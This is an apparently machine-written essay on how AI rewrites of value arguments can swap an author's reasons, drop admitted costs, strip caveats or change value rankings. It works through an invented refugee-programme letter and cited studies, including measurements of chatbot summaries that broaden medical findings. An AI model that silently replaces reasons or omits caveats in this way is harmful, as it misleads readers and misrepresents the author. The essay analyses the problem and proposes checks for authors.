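# When an AI rewrites a value argument for a new audience: adaptation, alteration and how authors can check

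## The parts of a value argument and the ways an AI adapts it

A value message is a text in which a person, the author, argues for something based on a value they hold. A letter to a newspaper against closing a hospital can be one, and so can a sermon on debt. Authors often want to reach readers who hold other values, and they can now use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to adapt the message. They paste in the text, describe the reader and ask for a new version. They then send out this adapted version under their own name.

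Many of the changes an AI makes, such as shortening sentences or adding a local example, don't alter the argument. But an AI can also replace the author's reason with one the reader will like better, or drop a drawback the author deliberately acknowledged, and the text will read just as smoothly. To tell these changes apart, we need terms for the parts of an argument and for what a rewriter can do to them.

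### What a message commits its author to

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, describe values as fairly stable principles that people apply across situations and use to make trade-offs. A stance is the author's position for or against a single proposition, including how strongly they hold it. People with quite different values can take the same stance.

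Take an invented letter from a resident of a small town:

> On balance, the council should renew its refugee programme for two years. People fleeing danger are owed safety whatever they can contribute, including those who cannot work. The programme costs each household 40 pounds a year, and it works only if the school gets two more teachers. Safety matters more than local savings when the two conflict.

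The letter is short, but it contains seven commitments, meaning things a reader could fairly hold the author to later.

- **C1, a recommendation:** the council should renew its refugee programme for two years.
- **C2, a reason:** people fleeing danger are owed safety whatever they can contribute.
- **C3, a scope:** this includes those who cannot work.
- **C4, an admitted cost:** the programme costs 40 pounds per household a year.
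- **C5, a condition:** it works only if the school gets two more teachers.
- **C6, a degree of confidence:** the case holds "on balance".
- **C7, a ranking:** safety ranks above local savings.

C1 states the stance, and C6 gives its strength. C2 is the justification for the stance and names the value behind it. C3 seems to follow from C2, since "whatever they can contribute" ought to cover people who can contribute nothing. But the author states it explicitly, so a reader who had pictured only able-bodied newcomers has to reconsider. C4 and C5 are awkward for the author because an opponent of the programme could quote them against it.

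C7, the ranking of values, is probably the easiest to overlook. Nearly everyone in the town may care about both safety and savings but still disagree about which should come first. A person who lists both values without ranking them has not told the council what to do when money runs short.

### How researchers sort a reader's values

Suppose the author wants to reach a neighbour who cares about loyalty and prosperity. Psychologists have a scheme that covers half of that description. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five groups:

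- care, the concern to prevent and relieve suffering;
- fairness, which takes in equality and discrimination;
- loyalty, which puts one's own group and its needs first;
- authority, or respect for tradition and rank;
- purity, the protection of what people hold clean or sacred.

*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies in which liberals relied on care and fairness more than on the other three moral foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly.

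The set of foundations isn't settled. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of research on political persuasion, mentions evidence for a further foundation of freedom. It also raises the possibility that fairness is two concerns, one for equality, which liberals stress, and one for proportionality, the idea that people should get out what they put in, which appeals more to conservatives. This matters for the refugee letter, because an AI told to "appeal to fairness" might write that everyone in danger deserves the same protection, or that people who work and pay in have earned their place. The second claim conflicts with C2.

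Prosperity is not one of the five foundations. A broader scheme, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has 19 values, including achievement, and arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values tend to fit together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh chose this scheme for their study of online arguments partly because it treats values as priorities that differ from person to person, even among people with the same politics. An author who tells an AI that the reader is "a conservative" leaves it to guess those priorities from a group average.

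### Moral reframing, personalisation and microtargeting

Moral reframing is arguing for the same position by appealing to values the audience holds. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh trace the idea to the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that a speaker persuades by starting from premises, values and priorities that the audience already accepts. In Feinberg and Willer's leading example, an advocate of same-sex marriage would ordinarily argue that gay Americans deserve equal rights, but might tell conservatives that gay Americans are proud patriots. Similarly, a supporter of military spending might tell liberals that the armed forces help to overcome income inequality and racial discrimination. Experiments suggest that such arguments can move opponents, yet people seldom write them unprompted. Feinberg and Willer report that fewer than 10% of participants in an earlier study of theirs did so, even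 when offered a cash prize for persuading the other side. They suspect that most people do not think of it or do not know how; a chatbot removes both obstacles.

Feinberg and Willer's definition keeps the position fixed but doesn't specify what happens to the author's original reason. In the marriage example, patriotism replaces equality. An advocate could just as well give both reasons, and Feinberg and Willer suggest mixing moral frames when an audience includes both supporters and opponents.

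Personalisation is adapting a text to what the writer knows about one reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, did this in the most literal way: they fed data about each user into prompts for GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI, which then wrote a political message for that user on the spot. Other researchers work with a profile that many readers share. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, sorted Americans into 24 profiles by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and had a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, write donation appeals for cancer charities to suit each one. (How much persuasive force such tailoring adds is in dispute, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.)

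An ordinary user might well type something similar to their prompt, which instructed the model to "tailor the tone, language, and message to resonate with this audience". The model could highlight values the reader would relate to but had to avoid false claims. That is reasonable for a charity appeal, since the model started from the charity's name and there was no existing argument to preserve. The same prompt would leave the AI free to change the author's reasons as well as the tone if the refugee letter were pasted in above it, as long as the new reasons were true.

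Microtargeting is sending different versions of a message to different narrow groups, based on data about them. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) divides it into three steps: a campaign collects personal data, uses the data to find groups likely to respond to a certain message, and sends each group a tailored version online. The difference from ordinary targeting depends less on the size of the audience than on how alike the campaign takes its members to be. In the paper's example, the Green Party in Amsterdam is doing ordinary targeting if it picks a neighbourhood with many Green voters and low turnout and sends everyone there the same leaflet. It is microtargeting if it finds that some residents want cheap solar panels, others want cars out of the centre and others want a more lenient immigration policy, and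 writes to each group about its own concern.

Political microtargeting can change the substance of a message as well as its wording. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2018) point out in *Online Political Microtargeting* that a party can choose which policies to present to each voter, so that families hear about family aid and students about student benefits. Each message can be accurate, but according to Dobber and colleagues, the voter loses sight of which issues the candidate cares about most. That is a value ranking, the same sort of commitment as C7.

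Hackenburg and Margetts use "microtargeting" for messages to single readers, while *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* extends it to both individuals and groups. It helps to distinguish microtargeting, which concerns who receives which version of an argument, from moral reframing, which concerns the values the argument appeals to, and personalisation, which concerns what the writer knows about the reader. A campaign can do all three with one text. The refugee author, who writes one letter to one neighbour, is not microtargeting. The European Union's regulation on political advertising draws a similar line. It defines targeting techniques by their use of personal data to select or exclude recipients, and it does not count political opinions that people express in a personal capacity as political advertising.

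### Two adapted versions of the refugee letter

Here are two invented results of asking an AI to adapt the letter for the neighbour who cares about loyalty and prosperity.

**Version A**

> Our town keeps its promises, and it promised a refuge to people fleeing danger. On balance, the council should renew the refugee programme for two years. The programme will cost each household 40 pounds a year, and it will work only if the school gets two more teachers. But people fleeing danger are owed safety whatever they can contribute, even if they cannot work, and their safety matters more than local savings when the two conflict.

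**Version B**

> The council should plainly renew its refugee programme for two years. Newcomers fill vacant jobs, and a town that fills its jobs prospers.

| Commitment | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| C1: renew for two years | keeps | keeps |
| C2: safety owed whatever they can contribute | keeps | replaces with the jobs reason |
| C3: includes those who cannot work | keeps | deletes |
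| C4: 40 pounds per household a year | keeps | deletes |
| C5: only with two more teachers | keeps | deletes |
| C6: "on balance" | keeps | replaces with "plainly" |
| C7: safety above local savings | keeps | deletes |
| New reason | the town keeps its promises | newcomers fill vacant jobs |

Both versions are competently written, and neither contains a false statement if the town did make a promise and does have vacancies. Version A appeals to the neighbour's loyalty but still states the cost to someone who cares about money. Version B is about a third as long and gives the neighbour nothing to object to. An author who mainly wants to win the vote could easily prefer Version B.

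### Four operations on an argument

In the first century, the Roman teacher Quintilian reported in *Institutio Oratoria* a division of grammatical errors in phrasing into addition, omission, substitution and transposition. His examples of omission include the Latin for "I come from Egypt" without the preposition it needs. The same four categories suit changes to an argument, but an omission from an argument is harder to notice than a missing preposition, which a listener hears as a mistake. When an AI takes out the condition about the teachers, the remaining sentences still read smoothly, so the neighbour can't tell that it was ever there.

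**Reordering** changes the sequence of commitments without removing any. Version A puts the cost and the teachers before the duty to people in danger, so the neighbour's likely worries come earlier. Readers may take whatever comes first as the main point and infer a ranking from the order. Here that can do little harm, because C7 gives the ranking explicitly. In a letter without C7, the order might be the only sign of which reason the author thought weightier.

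**Adding a reason** keeps the author's own reasons and adds another. The promise in Version A is an example. It adds an eighth commitment, because the author now claims that the town made a promise and that the promise counts in favour of renewal. If the author believes both, the letter has gained an argument. But if no one made such a promise, the author would be signing a claim that the AI invented.

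**Replacing a reason** means deleting the author's reason and adding another in its place. It deserves its own name because it is harder to notice than a deletion alone. A letter with no reason in it seems unfinished, and the neighbour might ask for one. Version B gives a respectable reason, about jobs, so nothing prompts the neighbour to ask what the author's reason was. Changing "on balance" to "plainly" is similarly hard to notice, because the letter still expresses a degree of confidence, though a higher one.

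**Deleting** removes a commitment without replacing it, as happens to C3, C4, C5 and C7 in Version B. Sometimes the reason is innocent, such as a length limit. Caffier and colleagues limited their appeals to 280 characters, the length of a post on Twitter, and the full refugee letter would not fit. At other times the AI deletes a commitment because the new audience would dislike it, which is selective omission. The 40 pounds could be deleted for either reason, and the finished text would look the same.

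The original letter and both versions take the same stance, so a clerk sorting the council's post into "for" and "against" would put them on the same pile. But the author also wrote to defend a value, and an adapted version can keep the stance while conveying a value, ranking, scope or strength that the author neither held nor agreed to. When does a change of emphasis or justification preserve the author's value, and when does it substitute another?

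## When a new justification changes the value

Suppose the council renews the refugee programme by a single vote. The programme will run for two years whether the deciding councillor feels a duty to people in danger or wants the local bakery to find staff. On a permissive view of adaptation, the shared outcome is enough. Version B recommends what the author recommended, and its argument about jobs only makes that recommendation easier to accept. On a stricter view, the reason is part of what the author conveys, so a neighbour who receives a different reason has received a different message.

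Legal scholars and political philosophers have debated for decades how people who disagree about religion and morality can justify laws to one another. Much of what they worked out applies to the refugee letter, although the permissive side of their debate supports Version B less than it first seems to.

### One policy, several reasons

*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle on an outcome, and perhaps on a modest principle that explains it, without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, three people can back the same law protecting endangered species, one out of an obligation to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein also discusses the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines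 for punishing crimes. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserve, and they had no evidence detailed enough to base sentences on deterrence, so they used the average of past sentences as their main guide.

Sunstein thinks such agreements have advantages. Busy people can reach them, and people with opposed convictions can avoid attacking what others care about most. Someone who loses a case isn't also told that their whole outlook is wrong.

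A related idea in political philosophy is convergence. Many liberal philosophers believe that a law is legitimate only if every reasonable citizen has a reason to endorse it. They assume that deep disagreement arises even when people reason normally under good conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. Most also require that everyone be able to accept the same reason. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier reject that requirement, as does Billingham in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*. On the convergence view, a law can be legitimate when a utilitarian accepts it because it increases happiness and a Christian accepts it because it agrees with the Bible.

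Jonathan Quong objects that this makes citizens insincere. (*Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* (Tyndal 2019) calls Quong's defence of shared reasons perhaps the most comprehensive.) Billingham explains the objection with two citizens, Alf and Betty, who support the same law on the basis of different worldviews. Each thinks the other's worldview is false, so Alf must think that Betty has no good reason to support the law. By going along with her support, he takes advantage of what he sees as her mistake.

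Billingham replies that people can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle, given what he knew, had good grounds to think that the sun went round the earth. Similarly, Deborah, who rejects the authority of the Torah, can see that Charles, who accepts it, has a reason not to eat pork. But Alf must not support a law when he knows that no one could justify it to Betty, for instance because she relies on information that he knows to be false. Billingham counts such support as manipulation.

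In the case of the refugee letter, an author who cares little about prosperity can still recognise that vacant jobs give the neighbour a reason to support renewal. But an author who sends Version B knowing that the AI made up the vacancies is manipulating the neighbour, even by Billingham's generous standard.

Convergence allows the neighbour to support the programme for the neighbour's own reasons, but it doesn't follow that the author supports it for those reasons. This is a problem for the permissive view. In the endangered-species example, nobody has to profess anyone else's reason, whereas Version B presents the neighbour's reason under the author's name. An author who took Sunstein's advice would say nothing about fundamentals, perhaps writing only that the programme has worked and should continue, which is different from professing someone else's reason.

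### Offering a reason one does not hold

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) describes an honest way to use other people's reasons, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what they believe to be the listener's basic doctrine and tries to show that it supports a conclusion the listener thought it ruled out. For example, a secular citizen might suggest to a religious one that toleration is a limit God sets on human liberty. The secular citizen doesn't claim to believe this, but offers it as something the religious citizen could consistently believe.

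Rawls attaches a condition. Conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative", and speakers must openly explain what they are doing and state that they do not assert the premises they argue from. Under that condition the jobs argument might read like this:

> I believe we owe safety to people in danger, regardless of what they can contribute. You may not agree, but I know you care about the town's prosperity. Newcomers fill vacant jobs, so you may have your own reason to support renewal.

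The neighbour still gets the argument about jobs, and also learns whose argument it is.

Rawls's wider theory of public reason would not require the author to write this way. He applies it to judges, officials and candidates for office, and exempts what he calls the background culture, the ordinary life of associations and the media. Presumably he would also exempt a private resident writing to a neighbour. But he worries that conjecture can be used to manipulate people, and that can happen as easily between neighbours as in politics.

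Micah Schwartzman, another philosopher of law, has a principle that sounds stricter but is easier to satisfy in one respect, because the reason people give need not be the one that first moved them. According to a 2011 article quoted in Bistagnino's *Deliberation without sincerity*, a person ought to advocate a proposal if and only if they believe that some reason justifies it and publicly assert that reason as sufficient. A citizen who supports a law on religious grounds can therefore argue for it on economic grounds, provided they believe the economic grounds are enough.

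So an author could send Version B sincerely, in this sense, if they believed that filling vacancies was enough to justify the programme. The refugee letter's author probably doesn't. They think the programme costs every household 40 pounds a year and will fail without two more teachers. They may well regard the jobs as a welcome extra that would not justify the programme on their own. In that case, Version B is insincere even if every sentence in it is true.

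If the author does think the jobs are enough, Version B is sincere but still not candid. Roughly, a sincere speaker doesn't assert what they disbelieve, while a candid one also volunteers what the listener would want to know. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) distinguishes the two and argues that judges owe the public sincerity, which demands less than full candour. Rawls's condition on conjecture requires candour, because the speaker has to reveal that they are arguing from other people's premises.

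Bistagnino finds a tension between Schwartzman's principle, which is based on respect for fellow citizens, and his defence of conjecture against the charge of insincerity. If respect always requires people to assert reasons they find sufficient, it is hard to see how it could also permit them to argue from premises they reject. The candid letter above seems to avoid this problem, since the author gives their own reason before turning to the neighbour's. Schwartzman also tries to answer the objection that an outsider may lack the authority to say what follows from someone else's beliefs. That objection is harder to avoid, because an AI working from the words "loyalty and prosperity" knows very little about this neighbour's beliefs.

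Bistagnino would replace sincerity with reliability, which allows strategy but forbids cheating. People cheat, on this account, when the reason they give is incompatible with their aim. The author wants safety for everyone in danger, and saying that newcomers fill jobs doesn't contradict that aim, so Version B would count as strategy. This seems too lenient, since a reason can be compatible with an aim and still support only part of it. But Bistagnino also expects people to handle their reasons predictably, and Version B does worse by that standard. A neighbour who read it would expect the author to lose interest once the town had filled its jobs.

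### Starting from premises the audience accepts

Adapting an argument to its audience is a legitimate part of arguing. Perelman, whose advice to start from what the audience accepts underlies moral reframing, argued this at length with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). On their account, an argument transfers the audience's agreement from the premises to the conclusion, so if a speaker starts from a premise the audience rejects, there is no agreement to transfer, however good the logic.

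If Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca are right, the author has to start from something the neighbour believes. But the neighbour believes many things, and someone who cares about loyalty and prosperity probably also thinks it wrong to send a family back to a war. The author can therefore look for premises that both people hold, and has to choose between borrowing one the author doesn't hold and failing to persuade only if they share none.

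Some evidence suggests that the overlap is often large enough. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh studied arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. Successful persuaders tended to express values close to those of the person they were addressing, partly from the start and partly as the conversation went on. Their success did not depend on moving far from the values they expressed elsewhere. This suggests that people can adapt to an audience without taking on values that aren't their own. But the finding is a correlation, and the researchers used an AI model to label the values, so it can't show that persuaders lose nothing by keeping to their usual values.

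The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser tried to say when adaptation goes too far. They used the term strategic manoeuvring for trying to win an argument while remaining reasonable. Arguers do this when they choose which points to make, adjust them to the audience and pick the wording. These choices are legitimate unless they break a rule of reasonable discussion, in which case the manoeuvre "derails" and becomes a fallacy. One rule forbids presenting a premise as common ground when it is not. Version A would break this rule if the town had never promised anyone a refuge.

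Version B is harder to fault when it is sent. Its reason is relevant, the neighbour accepts the premise, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser judge arguers by what they publicly commit themselves to, not by their private beliefs. But another of the rules requires people to withdraw a position when their defence of it has failed. Suppose the neighbour writes back that the last vacancy went to a school leaver in May. The author has offered no other defence, so they should now give up the position, but they won't want to because jobs were never their reason for holding it.

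### What a reason does after the vote

The neighbour's reply shows that the reason given for a conclusion also affects what people infer next. Sunstein concedes this, although his main theme is how far people can get without agreeing on reasons. He writes that judges who decide by analogy have to say why the earlier case came out as it did before they can tell whether the new one is similar. For example, an American employer may not fire someone for agreeing to serve on a jury, and lawyers infer that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to commit perjury either. That inference works if the first rule rests on the idea that employers can't make their staff break the law, but not if it rests on the courts' need for jurors.

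The same is true of the refugee letter. Its reason is that the town owes safety to people fleeing danger, whatever they can contribute. That reason determines who else the author's support covers, what would end that support, and what can outweigh it. A bad year for the town, for example, doesn't reduce its duty to someone in danger.

Replacing it with the reason in Version B changes all of this. A refugee who cannot work fills no vacancy, so the argument no longer covers them. The case for the programme weakens as employers fill their vacancies and lapses when they have all the staff they need. The wording of the recommendation is the same, but it now depends on the local economy.

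These three effects suggest three ways of comparing an adapted version with its original. A fourth check is to ask the author.

### New cases

The author can work out what each text implies about a person or situation that neither mentions. For example, a retired couple might be escaping a war, while an electrician from a peaceful country wants a better wage. The refugee letter gives a reason to help the couple but not the electrician. Version B does the reverse, because the electrician would fill a vacancy and the couple would not. So the new reason both narrows and widens the argument's scope.

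Version A leads to the same answers as the original because it keeps the duty to people in danger. But its added reason, that the town "keeps its promises", applies to other issues too. The neighbour may point out that the council also promised to freeze household charges, which the original letter did not commit its author to supporting.

One objection to this test is that authors often have no settled view on new cases. Sunstein observes that people may know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, and that they can agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it requires. An author may have no idea whether people fleeing a drought count as "fleeing danger", in which case there is no original answer to compare.

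The objection limits the test but does not defeat it. The test still works for cases the author is sure about, such as the retired couple, because the letter explicitly includes people who cannot work. Where the author is unsure, the test can show at most that an adapted version has settled a question the author left open. Version B does this with the drought because, under its reasoning, only the newcomers' ability to take the jobs matters. That is a change, but a much smaller one than excluding people the author meant to include.

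### Ranking under conflict

Rawls notes that political conceptions of justice may contain the same values but order or balance them differently. An author can check whether an adapted version keeps the original order by applying it to a case where the values conflict and seeing which one takes priority.

Suppose that filling the vacancies is worth 60 pounds a year to each household. At the present cost of 40 pounds, the original letter and both adapted versions support renewal. If the cost rose to 90 pounds, the original would still support renewal because it gives safety priority over local savings, and so would Version A. Version B would not, because it justifies the programme by prosperity, and the programme would then cost the town more than it brings in.

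But most messages are written to influence one decision. The council is voting on a programme that costs 40 pounds, and at that price the difference between the rankings doesn't affect the vote. Sunstein recommends raising the level of abstraction only when a case can't be decided otherwise, and an author might reasonably ask why they should defend a ranking here.

This is a good objection when nobody will revisit the decision, such as whether to hold a concert on Saturday or Sunday. It's weaker here because the letter asks for only two years, so the question will come back, possibly at a higher price, and the neighbour may have kept the letter. An author can therefore give this test more weight when the issue is more likely to return.

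### Defeat

Another way to compare the texts is to ask which facts would end the author's support. In the original letter, support would end if there were peace in the refugees' home country, because the newcomers would no longer be in danger, or if two teachers could not be found. In Version B, it would end if employers had filled their vacancies. Peace abroad would make no difference, since the newcomers could still take the jobs.

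Rawls gives a historical example of how much a justification can matter. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, he writes, Catholics and Protestants accepted toleration only as a truce, and either side would have imposed its own faith if it had become strong enough. While the two sides stayed evenly matched, their support for toleration could have looked like a principled commitment. *Motive Matters*, a paper on liberalism and insincerity, gives the modern example of a person who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, and who would not oppose it, or not as strongly, without that dislike. Other people take the same position on principle, but different facts would change their minds.

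Version A does well on this test. If someone searches the council's records and finds no promise, the author has to withdraw a sentence, but the duty to people in danger still supports the programme.

The serious difficulty is that an author may sincerely hold several reasons. Rawls mentions the American abolitionists and the civil rights movement, whose arguments had religious roots and also supported basic constitutional values. It would be silly to insist that only the religious reasons or only the constitutional ones were real. If an author believes that either the duty or the jobs would be enough on its own, no fact about jobs would end their support, but Version B still gives one of their true reasons.

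The test still works here if the author is clear about how the reasons combine. If each reason is sufficient, the author's support ends only when all of them fail, but if the author needs two reasons together, it ends when either fails. Version B presents one reason on its own, so the neighbour will assume that the author's support depends entirely on it. If the author has two sufficient reasons, this makes their support look more fragile than it is, but it doesn't attribute to them a value that isn't theirs. It does misattribute a value if the author regards jobs as a minor benefit.

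### The author's informed assent

The last test is to show the author the adapted version, explain what has changed and what follows from the change, and ask whether they will sign it. The explanation is essential because an author could sign Version B for its good writing without agreeing to exclude the retired couple.

Given that explanation, the author would probably sign Version A if the town's promise was real. The person who wrote "whatever they can contribute" seems very unlikely to approve Version B as a statement of their view, though they might approve it as a way to win the vote.

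That possibility is also the main objection to the test. Assent shows that the author permits the text, but people can permit a text that argues from a value they don't hold. The neighbour then gets a false picture of the author. A subtler problem is that a fluent argument about vacancies might persuade the author that they had cared about jobs all along. They would then sign in good faith, but the AI would have changed their value as well as their letter.

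Despite both points, the author's assent is still useful. Authors are entitled to change their argument, or even their mind, and an AI has not imposed a text on an author who knowingly adopted it. Whether the neighbour has been treated fairly is a separate question, better handled by Rawls's condition, which requires saying which premises are borrowed.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Version A | Version B |
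|---|---|---|
| New cases | covers the same refugees; adds a commitment to other promises | drops refugees who cannot work; takes in workers who are in no danger |
| Ranking under conflict | safety still above savings | cost wins once it exceeds the gain from filled jobs |
| Defeat | support survives if there was no promise | support ends when the vacancies do, but survives peace abroad |
| Informed assent | likely if the promise was real | unlikely as a statement of the author's view; possible as a tactic |

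The tests mostly agree about these two letters, but small changes to the example pull them apart.

If the town never made a promise, Version A still covers the same refugees as the original, keeps the same ranking and holds up under the same facts. An author who relied on those comparisons alone would approve it. If asked whether they agreed with it, they would notice at once that the promise was invented.

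A different conflict arises if the author is an atheist and the AI rewrites the letter for a devout reader. The AI keeps every other commitment but explains the duty by writing that God commands the town to shelter anyone in danger, whatever they can contribute. Both versions lead to the same conclusions in new cases and rank safety above savings, and any change in the refugees' situation would affect both or neither. There is a fair argument that the value hasn't changed, because the author's concern for people in danger keeps its full scope and weight, and only the explanation for it is new. But the author would now be professing a faith they don't hold. They could reasonably refuse to sign, or they could present the religious premise as the reader's own, as Rawls suggests.

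An author might sincerely think that the jobs alone would justify the programme and, after a full explanation, approve Version B. That would satisfy both the requirement of assent and the sincerity principle that Bistagnino quotes from Schwartzman. Yet the argument would still leave out the retired couple, and a rise in cost would still turn it against the programme. The author knows that their own support doesn't have these limits, but the neighbour doesn't.

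The tests can conflict because they measure different things. The new-cases, ranking and defeat tests compare what the two texts imply, while the assent test checks whether the author accepts responsibility for the difference. If the adapted version differs on who is covered, what takes priority or what would end the support, and the author hasn't knowingly agreed, the AI has altered the message. If the author has agreed, the message is now theirs, though they may need to add a sentence telling readers whose reasons these are. If the implications match but the author refuses to sign, the AI has most likely added something the author doesn't believe.

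An AI can also leave every reason in place and still mislead the neighbour. It only has to drop the 40 pounds.

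## Leaving out premises, caveats and costs

Suppose an AI adapts the refugee letter and deletes only the statement that the programme costs each household 40 pounds a year. The author believes every remaining sentence. But the neighbour now reads a case for the programme that mentions a condition but no price, and will probably conclude that renewal costs households little or nothing, which the author knows is false.

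### True sentences, false impressions

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people convey things they haven't stated. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and so is giving as much relevant information as the conversation needs. From that assumption they work out what the speaker means beyond the words, which Grice called an implicature. In one of his examples, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The reader infers that the student is no good at philosophy, because otherwise the professor would have praised his work.

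A reader of the shortened letter reasons in the same way and wrongly concludes that the price is minor, since someone asking the town to keep paying for a programme would normally mention a significant price. Keeping the admission that the school needs two more teachers makes the problem worse, because an author who volunteers one drawback seems to be listing them all.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul doubts that misleading people this way is any better than lying to them. In one of her cases, George cooks for Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in the food, he truthfully answers that he didn't, but he has used peanut oil. Saul thinks his choice of words makes the act no better than a lie. She accepts that preferring to mislead rather than lie can reveal something about a person's character,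 but she rejects the general rule that misleading is less wrong.

Many people seem to follow that rule when they mislead others. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examines paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. This differs from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which is passively failing to disclose something relevant. In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the breakdowns or claim there had never been any. Others could either admit them or reply, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble last week in freezing weather. In the first group 55% lied, while in the second 71% paltered, even though a lie gave an 80% chance of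 a one-dollar bonus and a palter only 60%. Participants also rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie.

In later experiments in the same paper, people who discovered that someone had paltered to them were less forgiving. They judged the paltering about as harshly as a lie, and even more harshly if it came in answer to a direct question.

Other researchers have since accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page where her co-authors report who handled the data for this paper, three of the four say she did not collect the data for the car experiment or the other main studies, and the fourth doesn't know. The same three say she was involved in a preliminary survey of 184 executives, so its finding that 52% reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations deserves less trust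 than the experiments.

Paltering involves knowing that the statements will mislead, so an author who sees that the rewrite omits the 40 pounds and sends it anyway is paltering. An author who sends it without checking is not, though the neighbour ends up with the same false belief.

### Misrepresenting the author and misleading the reader

The shortened letter can misrepresent the author, by putting their name to a message they don't believe and didn't agree to, and it can mislead the neighbour about the programme. These wrongs often happen together, but either can happen alone.

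If the author asked the AI to leave out the cost, the letter is what the author wanted, but it still misleads the neighbour, and the author is responsible. If the neighbour already knows the price from a council leaflet, the letter won't mislead them about the programme, but they may suspect the author of hiding the cost, even though the author admitted it in the original.

An author who misses the omission may later lose people's trust. Rogers and colleagues found that exposed paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, damaged reputations much as lying did. A neighbour who comes across the bill can't easily tell whether the author left it out by mistake or on purpose.

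### A missing premise

The problem depends on what the AI removes. For example, C2 supports renewal on the grounds that people fleeing danger are owed safety, regardless of what they can contribute. If the AI deletes C2 without replacing it, the letter recommends renewal but gives no reason for it.

Leaving a premise unstated is harmless when the reader will supply the one the author had in mind. People do it all the time, and the letter itself never explains that refugee children need schooling. But a neighbour who cares about prosperity may well assume that the newcomers will earn back the 40 pounds through work. The neighbour has then replaced the author's reason, with the same effect as if the AI had replaced it. C7, which ranks safety above local savings, would hint that the neighbour had guessed wrong, unless the AI has deleted that too.

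In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok to rewrite news articles in different styles, then asked three political scientists to review the results. One article dealt with a travel ban and a bombing. A rewritten version left out that the bomber was Egyptian, and the ban did not cover Egypt. Without that fact, the bombing looks like a good argument for the ban. One reviewer complained that readers now had to catch the illogical justification themselves. Some of the prompts told the models to leave out opposing views, so the example shows what such an omission does to an argument, not how often an AI makes one unasked.

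An author can also cause the gap by giving the AI a conclusion and leaving it to find the reasons. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by human contributors to public debates with essays on the same questions by five AI models. In one condition, they gave each model a human writer's main argument, short biography and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. In 16 debates where people and models had argued for the same conclusion, the overlap in supporting points was about 43%, no better than the 44% when the models had seen only the question. So knowing the writer's conclusion and background did little to help the models find the reasons people had given.

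### A missing caveat

C5 is the claim that the programme works only if the school gets two more teachers. If a rewrite omits C5, the author appears to claim that the programme works even without the extra teachers. Deleting a condition always makes a claim broader, and the author may have to defend something they explicitly chose not to claim.

The best measurements of this problem come from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten AI models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it met any of three conditions:

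- it made a general claim about a whole category, with no number or word such as "many" to limit it;
- it described the result in the present tense, as something that holds now and beyond the people studied;
- it recommended an action.

They then looked for summaries that contained a generalised conclusion when the original did not. For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other treatments. The summary by LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, left out the doses, the period and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

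Given a plain request to summarise 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 drew a broader conclusion than the original in 71 cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48, DeepSeek in 29 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14. Each model drew a narrower conclusion in two or three cases.

Shortening alone could produce some of this imbalance, because summaries have to drop detail, and dropping qualifications makes claims broader. But human experts had also summarised the 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion compared with the human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might do worse than these human writers, who were specialists addressing other specialists.

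When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion roughly doubled overall. DeepSeek's rate rose from 29 cases in 100 to 67 and ChatGPT-4o's from 48 to 61, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. The cause is unknown. An author who adds "be accurate" to a request still needs to read the result.

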